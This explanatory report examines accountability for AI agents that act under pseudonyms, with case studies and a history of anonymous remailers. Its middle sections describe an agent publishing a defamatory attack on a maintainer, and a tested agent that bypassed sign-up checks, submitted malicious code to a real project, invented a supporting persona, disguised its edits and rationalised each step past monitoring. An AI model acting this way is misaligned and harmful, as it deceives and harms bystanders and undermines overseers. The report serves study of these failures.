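# Accountability for AI agents that act under pseudonyms online

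## What accountability asks of an agent acting under a pseudonym

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions online over many steps, such as posting, buying or submitting code, with little human direction. Agents often do this through ordinary user accounts, and the account name may not show that software is posting or who started it. In early 2026, one agent wrote code and blog posts as "MJ Rathbun". When such an agent defames someone, cheats a buyer or floods a service with requests, the injured party often has little more than a name and a record of what happened. Accountability means that somebody answers for the harm. The simplest way to achieve it would be to require a legal name behind every account, but that would also expose people who have good reasons to use a pseudonym.

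Researchers define "agent" differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, counted a system as an agent only if it could work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. A chatbot that drafts an insult for its user to post would not meet this definition, but a system that plans a campaign, opens the account and posts the insult would.

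### Who is behind the account, and who holds the records

In a hypothetical case, a company that sells water filters pays a freelance marketer to promote it. The marketer sets up an agent named Tessa Quill and leaves it running on a home-repair forum, where it answers plumbing questions and occasionally recommends the filters. One night it falsely claims that a rival's filters leach lead.

The marketer is the operator, the person or organisation that sets up the agent and keeps it running. The filter company is the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts. Often one person is both operator and principal. The forum is the platform, the service where the account exists. The model provider is the company that serves the AI model the agent runs on. If the marketer had downloaded a model and run it at home, there would be no model provider.

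| Party | Records it probably holds | What those records lack |
|---|---|---|
| Forum (platform) | Posts, times, sign-up e-mail, network addresses | Whether software wrote the posts, which model, who hired whom |
| Model provider | Text sent to the model and text returned, times, billing account | Where the text ended up |
| Marketer (operator) | Instructions, the agent's own logs, passwords, the contract | Very little, but the marketer has the least reason to share them |
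| Filter company (principal) | The contract and invoices | Possibly everything the agent did |
| Rival firm (injured party) | The public post | Nearly all of the above |

Attribution means establishing which agent did something and which person or organisation stands behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to evidence being scattered between the provider and the site where the agent acts. It assumes that the provider logs every call, with its input, output, time, session and account, though a real provider may keep less. Even a full log would not show that a paragraph of output was later posted on a forum, and the forum's log would not show which provider to ask.

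A real example is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own tests. It became clear whose agent was responsible only when the two investigations connected. Both were technology companies with their own logs and investigators, which a maker of water filters may not have.

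The provider has no log when an operator runs a downloaded model. Chocron and colleagues leave agents that run on the operator's own machines out of their scope, which is a large exclusion. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and noted that people can use and alter the downloadable models without the developer's oversight.

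### Anonymity, pseudonyms and real names

Anonymity, pseudonymity and real-name identification differ in what an onlooker can link. Under anonymity, nobody can link an action to a person or to that person's other actions. A pseudonym is a lasting name that links a user's actions to one another but not to a legal identity. Readers who have seen four hundred posts by "Tessa Quill", for example, can use them to judge the next one. Real-name identification also links the posts to a legal person. These terms already allow for agents, since *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) says that the holder of a pseudonym may be a person, an organisation or only a computer.

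Whether someone is anonymous also depends on who is looking. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), an Internet Architecture Board guide for engineers, defines an anonymous person as one whom a given observer cannot pick out of a set of people. The set shrinks as the observer knows more. To the forum's readers, Tessa Quill could be almost anyone. The forum's administrators can narrow that down with an e-mail address, and the marketer's internet provider may have a name and a bank account on file.

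People need this cover for reasons that have nothing to do with agents. A dissident may face prison for a post, and a whistleblower may lose a job. Someone who has left a violent partner may want to ask for advice without the partner finding out where they are. Cooper and colleagues argue more generally that identification can stifle what people do and say, and make it easier for governments and others to control them. Some of this damage comes before anyone misuses a record, because people who expect exposure keep quiet.

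Operators have a claim to privacy too, though usually a weaker one. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, point out that a small business running an agent has a real interest in not revealing its legal identity to every platform and trading partner the agent deals with. They work for the bodies behind China's national agent-identity system, which their paper describes. The two claims can also coincide, since a dissident may well use an agent to publish.

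### Addresses, signatures and proofs

Three pieces of machinery come up in nearly every attempt to reconcile the two aims.

An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection so that other computers can send data back to it. Every website a person visits receives this address, and many sites log it. The address alone reveals the network provider and the approximate region. Identifying the subscriber requires the provider's records, and a household or a whole university may share the connection. An agent on a rented server shows the server company's address, so tracing it leads to whoever rented the server.

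A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a short string, which anyone with the public key can check against the message. If one letter changes, the check fails. If the check passes, the reader knows that the holder of the key signed exactly this text, but doesn't learn the holder's legal name. Pfitzmann and Hansen call an identifier that works this way a digital pseudonym.

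A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The usual illustration involves a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Someone who can see the colours is always right. Someone who is guessing has a one in two chance each round, so the chance of guessing correctly for *n* rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, which is under one in a million after 20. The friend is eventually convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Cryptographers have built versions for statements such as "I am on the list of members". An anonymous credential, which often relies on such proofs, is a digital token that proves a fact about its holder, such as membership, without revealing who the holder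 is.

### Four questions that look like one

Someone who demands to know "who is behind this account" may be asking any of these:

- Is this a machine?
- Is it the same account holder as before?
- How many accounts does one person control?
- Who answers for it?

A bot-disclosure law requires that people learn when they are dealing with an automated system. If Tessa Quill's profile carried the label "automated account", the rival firm would know that it was dealing with a machine but would be no closer to identifying the marketer. Such labels are also uncommon. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of their 30 products. Seven products had published stable identifiers and address ranges that let a website recognise them, but recognising a product does not reveal which customer sent the agent.

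A signature on every post would show that the same key holder wrote them all, but not whether the marketer also runs thirty other accounts that post in agreement. Using many accounts that appear to be separate users to gain influence or evade limits is called a Sybil attack. People usually propose proof of personhood as the remedy, which is evidence that an account belongs to a human who holds no other account of that kind, without naming the human. This limits the number of accounts, but it cannot stop the human from letting an agent write the posts on the one permitted account.

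A court could establish that the filter company is behind Tessa Quill without settling whether a person or a program wrote the lie. An agent identifier is a verifiable label attached to an agent's actions that points to the agent, its provider or its principal. It may help establish who is accountable, depending on which of the three it points to. It can still lead to the wrong party, as when it names what He and colleagues call a straw principal, a definite legal person who is not the party actually responsible.

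### From harm to remedy

In *Accountability in Computing*, Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2020) found no agreed definition of accountability in computer science or outside it. They placed the term's various uses on a timeline of prevention, violation, detection, evidence, judgment and punishment. It also matters to the people harmed that the harm stops and that someone makes up for it. Accountability here therefore requires noticing the harm, attributing it, stopping it, obtaining a remedy and deterring further harm, in that order.

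Someone must be able to notice the harm and have somewhere to report it. A false claim about lead is easy to spot, but thirty accounts that each lean slightly towards one brand are harder to spot because no single post is wrong. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest incident-reporting channels open to people and other agents.

Attribution needs two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to a legal person, and He and colleagues leave it to a legal proceeding to join them. The rival firm might seek an unmasking order, which is a court order requiring a platform or network provider to reveal who is behind an account. This can work, and Chocron and colleagues concede that existing methods suffice for individual incidents, but they worry about volume because each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations. The Institute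 for Security and Technology's workshop summary, *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), adds that current logging practice is based on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each online action.

Stopping the harm requires a way to identify and block the agent, which need not involve a name. Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, give the example of a search engine's crawler that indexes pages a website has asked it to leave alone. The site's managers can identify the crawler from their access logs and bar it. The forum can suspend Tessa Quill in the same way, but the marketer can bring the agent back under another name within minutes. The model provider can block the agent more effectively, because closing the billing account stops every persona that runs through it, at least until the operator opens another.

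A remedy needs either a way to undo the act or somebody who can pay. Chan and colleagues discuss rollbacks, which void or reverse an agent's actions and suit a mistaken booking better than a lie that thousands have read. The sources disagree about payment. He and colleagues argue that only a path to a definite legal person carries legal force, because one can watch an anonymous actor in every detail and still have nobody to sue. Pfitzmann and Hansen had already described a way around this, in which the holder attaches funds to a pseudonym and injured parties claim against them. Alternatively, an identity broker checks the holder's identity and discloses it only under conditions set in advance. A deposit can compensate injured parties without identifying the holder, but only up to the amount deposited, and requiring enough to cover a ruined business would keep most ordinary people off the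 forum.

Deterrence needs a consequence that the wrongdoer wants to avoid. *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) defines an entity as accountable for obeying a rule if, whenever it breaks the rule, there is a non-zero probability that it is, or could be, punished. Punishment means that the entity ends up worse off than if it had not broken the rule. This can happen without anyone identifying the violator or noticing the violation. For example, in a sealed auction where the top bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidders who misstate what the item is worth to them risk overpaying or missing a good purchase, even if no official intervenes.

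A "non-zero" chance of punishment is a low bar, though. A one-in-a-million chance of a fine meets the definition but deters hardly anyone. To deter a calculating operator, the chance of punishment multiplied by the loss has to exceed the gain. If the only loss is an account that costs pennies to replace, that product is close to zero no matter how reliably the forum suspends offenders.

### What changes when the account holder is an agent

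Chocron and colleagues observe that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people. Agents use many of the same accounts and networks and leave many of the same traces, but they have no body. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib stress in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that agents can copy, split, merge and vanish. Anyone with an agent's files can start twenty copies, wipe their memories, rename them and run them day and night.

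Because an agent can run as many copies, ways of judging accounts that work tolerably well on humans become less reliable. A forum moderator who sees one account post for thirty hours without a break can suspect a machine, but twenty copies can take shifts so that no one account posts for that long. A person guards a signing key, but an agent's key is a file that can be copied with the agent, so "the same key holder as before" may refer to any of the twenty copies. Chan and colleagues speak of agent instances, each with its own user, history and tools, because two instances of one system may behave differently and deserve different treatment.

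A court also cannot punish an agent as it punishes a person. Agents are not legal entities, they cannot go to prison, and an operator whose agent is shut down can simply start another. The usual conclusion is that any sanction must fall on a human or an organisation. Arbel and colleagues partly disagree. They argue that a sanction that set back an agent's goals could change its behaviour, if the law could tell one agent from another. They call this "thick" identity, as opposed to "thin" identity, which ties an action to a human. Their scheme depends on a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by people. Until a legislature creates one, courts can sanction only the human or organisation.

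Sometimes the responsible party is hard to identify even when every record is available. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility of an autonomous system with no human operator, and warns that responsibility can become too diffuse to be effective. Tessa Quill has an operator, but responsibility for its posts is still diffuse. The marketer could truthfully say that the agent was never told to mention lead, the filter company that it bought publicity, the model provider that it sold access to a model, and the forum that it hosts whatever its members write. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology workshop saw value in settling such cases beforehand, with rules such as strict liability that specify which party is responsible for each stage of an agent's operation.

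## Two AI agents that acted under assumed names in 2026

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. In July an agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, invented several people to get malicious code into a stranger's software. Both agents worked on GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code and discuss changes to it. Anyone with an account can propose a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Maintainers often know little about a newcomer beyond the account's name, its history and the code itself.

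### MJ Rathbun and matplotlib

Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected a pull request from an AI agent using the account "crabby-rathbun". The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog attacking him personally, and linked to the post from the discussion of the rejected code. Shambaugh, who described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog, considers the post defamatory and thinks it was meant to shame him into accepting the change. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

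Shambaugh already knew that he was dealing with software, because the account presented itself as an OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw is a program that lets people run an AI model as an agent on the open internet. He could therefore tell that the rant did not come from an obsessive person who might come after him physically, but this did not help him identify who had started the agent. A reader of the blog ran an image search on the profile picture and found Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943.

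Shambaugh asked for help with forensic tools, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to chart the account's public activity on GitHub. Shambaugh extended it into a fuller data set and found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 unbroken hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this period. He took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was running by itself, which seems right, but an operator could have sent it an instruction at any point in those 59 hours without leaving a trace on GitHub. Shambaugh also plotted activity by time of day. He concluded that this pattern probably reflected when American users were awake, since the agent was often replying to other people.

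He then asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. Claimants could stay anonymous, but to prove ownership they had to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts. This works much like a digital signature.

The agent's own comments were little help. In one, it said that its operator had told it to stop wasting time arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight.

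Shambaugh could compare the incident with an error in the news coverage of it. A reporter at the technology news site Ars Technica used AI to produce quotations that Shambaugh had never spoken. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and they knew whom to blame. Software had produced false text about Shambaugh in both cases, but the agent, unlike the news site, had no reputation to lose.

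### The operator's anonymous statement

The operator came forward six days after the attack but remained anonymous. In a statement that The Shamblog reproduces in part, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether software could contribute to open-source scientific projects. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data.

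The operator also switched between several models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. This makes the evidence problem that Chocron and colleagues described considerably worse. Even an investigator who learned one provider's name would find only part of the agent's work in its logs, and perhaps not the relevant part.

By the operator's account, the agent had little supervision. It set itself scheduled reminders to look for projects, propose fixes and answer comments, and it kept a blog so that the operator could read about its work there instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and after hearing of the bad reaction told the agent only to act more professionally. The agent continued submitting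 code to other projects and blogging for the rest of the six days, and the operator did not explain why it was left running. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down and for GitHub to keep its account up as a public record. The account has since gone inactive.

The statement included the agent's personality file. An OpenClaw agent has no memory of earlier sessions, so it reads such files at the start of each one to learn what it is and how to behave. Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to hold strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. The one firm rule was not to be obnoxious or leak private information, and everything else was permitted. The file also invited the agent to rewrite it, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had been added.

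Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate prompts to get past its training, and this file had none. The agent had separately published the same text without the last several lines. The match makes the file only slightly more credible, because the operator could also post to the agent's blog.

Shambaugh put odds on three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence he gives |
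|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | The 59-hour record; long posts in quick succession, with invented facts, too fast for a person; a writing style unlike the operator's; an apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | Nobody can verify the statement; the operator could send messages throughout, waited six days and gave a half-hearted apology; a RATHBUN crypto coin appeared within two hours of the story spreading |
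| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook, a site for AI agents |

These are the judgements of one person, the injured party, though he had no obvious reason to favour the explanation kindest to the operator. He attributes the coin more to opportunists than to the operator. Within the 75%, he leaves open whether the operator wrote a combative file or the agent made it combative through its own edits, and he suspects some of each. The evidence that could settle this, such as the file's edit history and the messages between operator and agent, was never public.

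The operator is responsible whether the agent acted alone or the operator ordered the attack, though the blame is heavier in the second case. Even if the agent acted alone, the operator had given it a blog, let it publish posts without reading them first, and kept it running after the harm was known. Shambaugh argues that the danger to others is also similar in both cases, because this kind of harassment is easy to carry out and hard to trace. He found some clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

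### The invented reviewers

The agent in the July test hid much more. The institute was running cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most of the 19 actions, however, came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

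XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reconstructs that effort. The agent first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed. It then concluded that the target system fetched software from GitHub, and chose a project there without properly checking whether the target used it. The target did not, and the project's developer had nothing to do with the test. The agent got around GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted a pull request containing malicious code, and e-mailed the developer to urge approval. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the whole attempt lasted 34 hours.

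Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student from Turkey, noticed the code an AI agent had submitted and warned the maintainer. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI开小号骗人，被大学生抓包了* (2026), says that he had applied for more than 20 internships without success and was working on open-source projects to improve his CV. The account that had submitted the code denied that anything was wrong and argued with him at length. The same agent then joined the discussion from a second account as "Lena Brandt", claiming to be an engineer from Germany who had checked the code and found it safe. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, relaying a Reuters story, describes the second account as an attempt to discredit Demir.

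When a reviewer pointed out specific problems, the agent claimed they were an honest mistake and appeared to fix them while trying to restore the malicious code. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and considered starting over under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change.

The maintainer could see the proposed code, some e-mails and a disagreement between people who seemed to be strangers. Nothing in the exchange identified the submitter as software, connected it to Lena Brandt, or pointed to a British government body. Demir learned that he had been arguing with software only when the institute contacted him. The project was protected because code can be inspected no matter who sends it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the submission opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. A person reading product advice on a forum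 has no comparable test and relies much more on who seems to be agreeing with whom.

### How the institute found out

The institute noticed through its security monitoring, which on the morning of 28 July flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the pull request. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI concedes that general monitoring caught it after the fact, and that monitoring designed to watch the test live could have caught it sooner.

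The institute published its account on 4 August, after telling GitHub, helping to remove what the agent had left behind, and arranging for GitHub to notify the users involved. In this case the operator came forward to the injured parties, whereas Shambaugh was an injured party trying to identify the operator. The institute had the agent's instructions, a record of its actions and the text of its reasoning, and it chose to disclose what had happened.

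The test conditions were unusual, and the institute acknowledges that it contributed to the result. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought such instructions necessary. Some task instructions also mistakenly prohibited use of the network that the intended solution required. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with those instructions. The faulty instructions only partly explain the behaviour, since AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

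The agents used an internet connection the institute had given them, so they did not break out of their test environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and cautions that a handful of events under very specific conditions cannot show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also points out that the tested configurations are not sold commercially. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited customers for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. Those customers are much closer to the test conditions than the public is. AISI also judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on alert humans.

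### Did the agent take real people for simulated ones?

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they had been made up for the exercise. If it mistakenly believed this, labelling tests more clearly might prevent a repeat. In August the institute could not say how far the agent had believed it. The institute and Anthropic each published a follow-up on 23 October.

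Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for the institute. On long tasks, software periodically summarises a model's earlier work, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns using simulated websites. In separate trials, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

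With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When left to continue the task, it attacked anyway, and it did so in every sample even with all 16 additions. The attacks mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and they still occurred in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers note that a real operator would normally put such a limit in the main instructions, not in a summary. Still, the drop from every sample to 12% suggests that it matters a good deal whether an operator explicitly prohibits an action.

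The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning", probably directed at finishing the task, though they describe their evidence about its cause as indirect. Such reasoning makes harm harder to notice, even for an operator who keeps complete logs. After an earlier incident of its own, Anthropic had found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning included an excuse for each step.

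The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 0% to 8% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm. In one excerpt, it gave up because it could not get an e-mail account or pass GitHub's test for human users. If that is typical, sign-up checks stopped some attempts that the model would otherwise have continued.

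Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company's description of the invented identities as "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations found much less of this behaviour in newer Anthropic models. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that the newer models had simply recognised that their conduct was being tested. That possibility came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but far more often in those of its successors. The improvement may be real, but it is still too uncertain for a maintainer dealing with an unknown agent to rely on.

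The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it resumed most evaluations around the start of October with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. According to iTnews, it had also scanned some 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar unnoticed behaviour. Steps like these help an operator learn what its agents did, but nothing obliged Rathbun's operator to take them.

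### The four questions applied

Anyone who looked at Rathbun's account could see that Rathbun claimed to be a machine. Such a claim can be false, and Shambaugh put the chance of a human impostor at 5%, but he was not misled about what he was dealing with. Demir was misled, because the institute's agent presented itself as two human developers, one of them with a nationality and a profession.

Rathbun kept the same name, so readers could follow its conduct from the rejected code to the attack and the apology. The operator once posted to the same blog, and Shambaugh could tell from the spelling mistakes and a different style of apostrophe. The test agents' accounts lacked this continuity. AISI found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and followed these instructions,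 so several agents could act through one account. A single agent was also behind both Lena Brandt and her supposed colleague.

*How many accounts does one person control?* Rathbun's known posts on GitHub and its blog were all openly the work of one agent. GitHub users could not check whether its operator ran other agents, but the attack did not depend on any. The July attempt did depend on extra accounts, which made it a very small Sybil attack. That scale was enough because, in a discussion among three or four people, one invented reviewer can make a suspicious student the only one with doubts.

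Neither agent's account indicated who was responsible for it. Demir would have learned something important from a label reading "AI agent", but Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with one and still had nobody to hold responsible. He therefore called for agents to carry identification, for operators to be liable and traceable, and for platforms to enforce the rules. The institute had a public address, and The Record reported that its disclosure and similar ones had raised questions about liability. Those questions could arise only because the institute had come forward under its own name. Rathbun's operator also came forward but remained anonymous. In neither case did the people affected trace the agent to its operator themselves.

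## Anonymous remailers: anon.penet.fi and its successors

People could act under untraceable names online long before AI agents existed. In the 1990s they often used anonymous remailers, servers that accepted an e-mail, removed the sender's name and address, and sent it on. Their operators had to decide whether to record who was behind each name, and courts had to decide who could see those records.

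### One message through anon.penet.fi

Johan Helsingius ran anon.penet.fi in his spare time from 1993 to 1996, on a computer in his home in Helsinki. The service was free and needed no special software. By the time it closed, it had more than half a million users and forwarded 7,500 messages a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internet Figure Pulls Plug on His Anonymity Service* (1996). Its frequent users included suicide counselling groups and human rights organisations.

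Suppose a woman wants to ask a newsgroup, a public discussion group on the Usenet network, for advice on leaving a violent partner. She e-mails her question to anon.penet.fi and names the newsgroup as its destination. The server looks for her address in a table and, if it is new, adds it and assigns it a number, say an200417. It then replaces her name and address with that number and passes the message to the newsgroup. A reader who wants to answer privately writes to an200417 at the server, which finds the number in the table and forwards the answer to her real address. The server gives the reader a number too, so neither learns who the other is.

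The number served as the user's pseudonym. The server needed a table linking numbers to addresses to deliver replies, so Helsingius could not offer replies without being able to unmask every user. Anyone else who obtained the table could do the same, and Mazières and Kaashoek (1998), in *The Design, Implementation and Operation of an Email Pseudonym Server*, point out that an intruder had to break into only one machine to get it. Messages also travelled unencrypted, so an eavesdropper could match senders to numbers without access to the server.

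### The demands for the table

In February 1995 a lawyer for the Church of Scientology told the Helsinki police that a user of the remailer had stolen a file from an internal church computer. The police first wanted the identities of all users, about 200,000, but Helsingius persuaded them to accept one. *The Church of Scientology vs. anon.penet.fi* (Newman, 1996) gives a chronology of what followed. On 8 February, under a search warrant, Helsingius gave the police the address behind an144108, which was an alumni account at the California Institute of Technology. Private investigators for the church went to Caltech the same day. Caltech refused to tell them who held the account but later gave the name to Los Angeles detectives, who promised not to pass it on. Newman thinks the church contacted the user soon afterwards.

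The remailer's table contained only email addresses, so identifying a person also required Caltech's record. Even so, an address that Helsingius had disclosed to the police reached one party's private investigators within hours.

The church returned in 1996 with a copyright complaint after someone used the remailer to post its confidential scriptures. Helsingius refused to identify the sender. His press release, *Johan Helsingius Gets Injunction in Scientology Case* (1996), sets out both sides' arguments. He maintained that the Finnish constitution protected confidential messages, and that the police could not override this in a preliminary investigation of a minor offence. On 22 August the Helsinki District Court ordered him to disclose the sender's address. It reasoned that a witness cannot withhold what he knows, and that the law does not protect messages sent to a public newsgroup. Helsingius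 replied that a sender's identity should stay protected after a message is published, as a newspaper source's does after a story is printed.

He announced the closure on 30 August. He told the Los Angeles Times that suspicion of any crime, however minor, would now be enough to unmask a sender, and that he would be in court all the time. Authorities in an Asian country were already asking for the identity of a user who had criticised a former government minister.

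Five days before the closure, the British newspaper the Observer had accused him of handling most of the child pornography on the internet. *Johan Helsingius closes his Internet remailer* (1996) reports that the Finnish police investigated and found the claim groundless, and that he had stopped the server from carrying pictures a year earlier. Helsingius said the article had nothing to do with his decision. Interviewed for *Scientology Case and Finnish Law Blamed for Demise of Remail Service* (Mendels, 1996), he again gave weak legal protection for privacy as the reason. An appeal court suspended the order in September but upheld it the following June, according to *Julf ordered to reveal anon IDs* (1997), a post on the Cypherpunks mailing list.

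### Three relays and no table

*Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (Chaum, 1981) had already proposed a way to forward mail without such a table. It described a computer called a mix, which forwards messages in a way that hides which incoming message became which outgoing one. The mix relies on the same kind of key pairs as digital signatures, but uses them for encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, and only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

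Suppose that Ana writes to Ben through three relays. Her software wraps the message in layers, starting with the innermost. It encrypts the text for Ben, adds Ben's address and encrypts the result for relay 3. Then it adds relay 3's address and encrypts everything for relay 2, and finally does the same for relay 1. In a slightly adapted version of Chaum's notation, where K(…) means "encrypted with this party's public key", she sends:

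K₁(R₁, relay 2, K₂(R₂, relay 3, K₃(R₃, Ben, K_Ben(R₀, M))))

M is the message, and each R is a string of random characters that the recipient of that layer throws away. Without these strings, someone watching relay 1 could re-encrypt an outgoing message with relay 1's public key and see which incoming message it matched.

Each relay removes one layer, finds the next address and sends the rest on.

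| Relay | Receives from | Sends to | Does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Relay 2 | That Ben is the recipient, or what the message says |
| 2 | Relay 1 | Relay 3 | Who wrote it, who will get it, or what it says |
| 3 | Relay 2 | Ben | That Ana wrote it, or what it says |

If Ana were posting to a newsgroup, she would have no single recipient to encrypt the message for, so relay 3 could read the text but not tell who wrote it.

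Even with encryption, someone watching the traffic could link a message entering a relay to one of similar length leaving a second later. A mix therefore collects a batch of messages of equal size and sends them out in sorted order. It also discards duplicates, because a message that went in twice would otherwise come out twice and be identifiable. Chaum showed that one honest mix in the series is enough to hide the link, so Ana's message can be traced only if all three relays collude.

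In the 1990s, a group of privacy activists called the Cypherpunks built remailers that used layered encryption. However, the messages varied in size, and an attacker could resend an old one to see where it went. Mixmaster, the successor to these remailers, made all messages the same size, rejected repeats and shuffled messages better. Tor later applied layered encryption to live connections such as web browsing.

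Mixmaster offered no way to reply to an unknown sender, so it provided anonymity but not pseudonyms. Pseudonym servers made replies possible by using the older Cypherpunk relays. Mazières and Kaashoek started one at MIT, nym.alias.net, in June 1996. For each pseudonym, the server stored a public key, some settings and a "reply block", which contained directions to the user's real address, encrypted in layers like Ana's message. When mail arrived for a pseudonym, the server attached the reply block and sent both to the first relay. Each relay could open one layer and learn only the next stop, so only the last relay saw the final address. Users who did not want to trust even that relay could have their mail posted, still encrypted, to a public newsgroup that machines around the world copied, and collect it there.

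Users signed outgoing mail with a private key to prove it was theirs. The system was much less convenient than anon.penet.fi, and far fewer people used it. Mazières and Kaashoek counted between 2,000 and 3,000 active accounts and estimated that users sent over 500 messages a day. More than 200 users answered an anonymous survey. Some lived under oppressive governments, some wanted to discuss alcoholism or depression, a few had reported illegal activity, and a surprising number wanted a free e-mail address. A small minority admitted to abuses such as software piracy, though people who abused the service had little reason to reply.

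### Abuse without attribution

Mazières and Kaashoek kept no mail logs and could not identify their users, so they had to limit harm without knowing who was causing it. They met most of the following in their first two years:

| Abuse | Countermeasure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harassing e-mail | Recipients could block all further anonymous mail to their address | Available on the Mixmaster remailer that they also ran; the pseudonym server never needed it |
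| A pyramid-scheme letter to tens of thousands of people; later, 25-megabyte messages that filled the disk | A daily limit on each pseudonym's incoming mail, later extended to outgoing mail | Angry replies pushed the pyramid sender over the limit, which disabled the account |
| Floods of mail to the server | Limits per sender, based on recent counts held in memory and never saved to disk | Quite effective |
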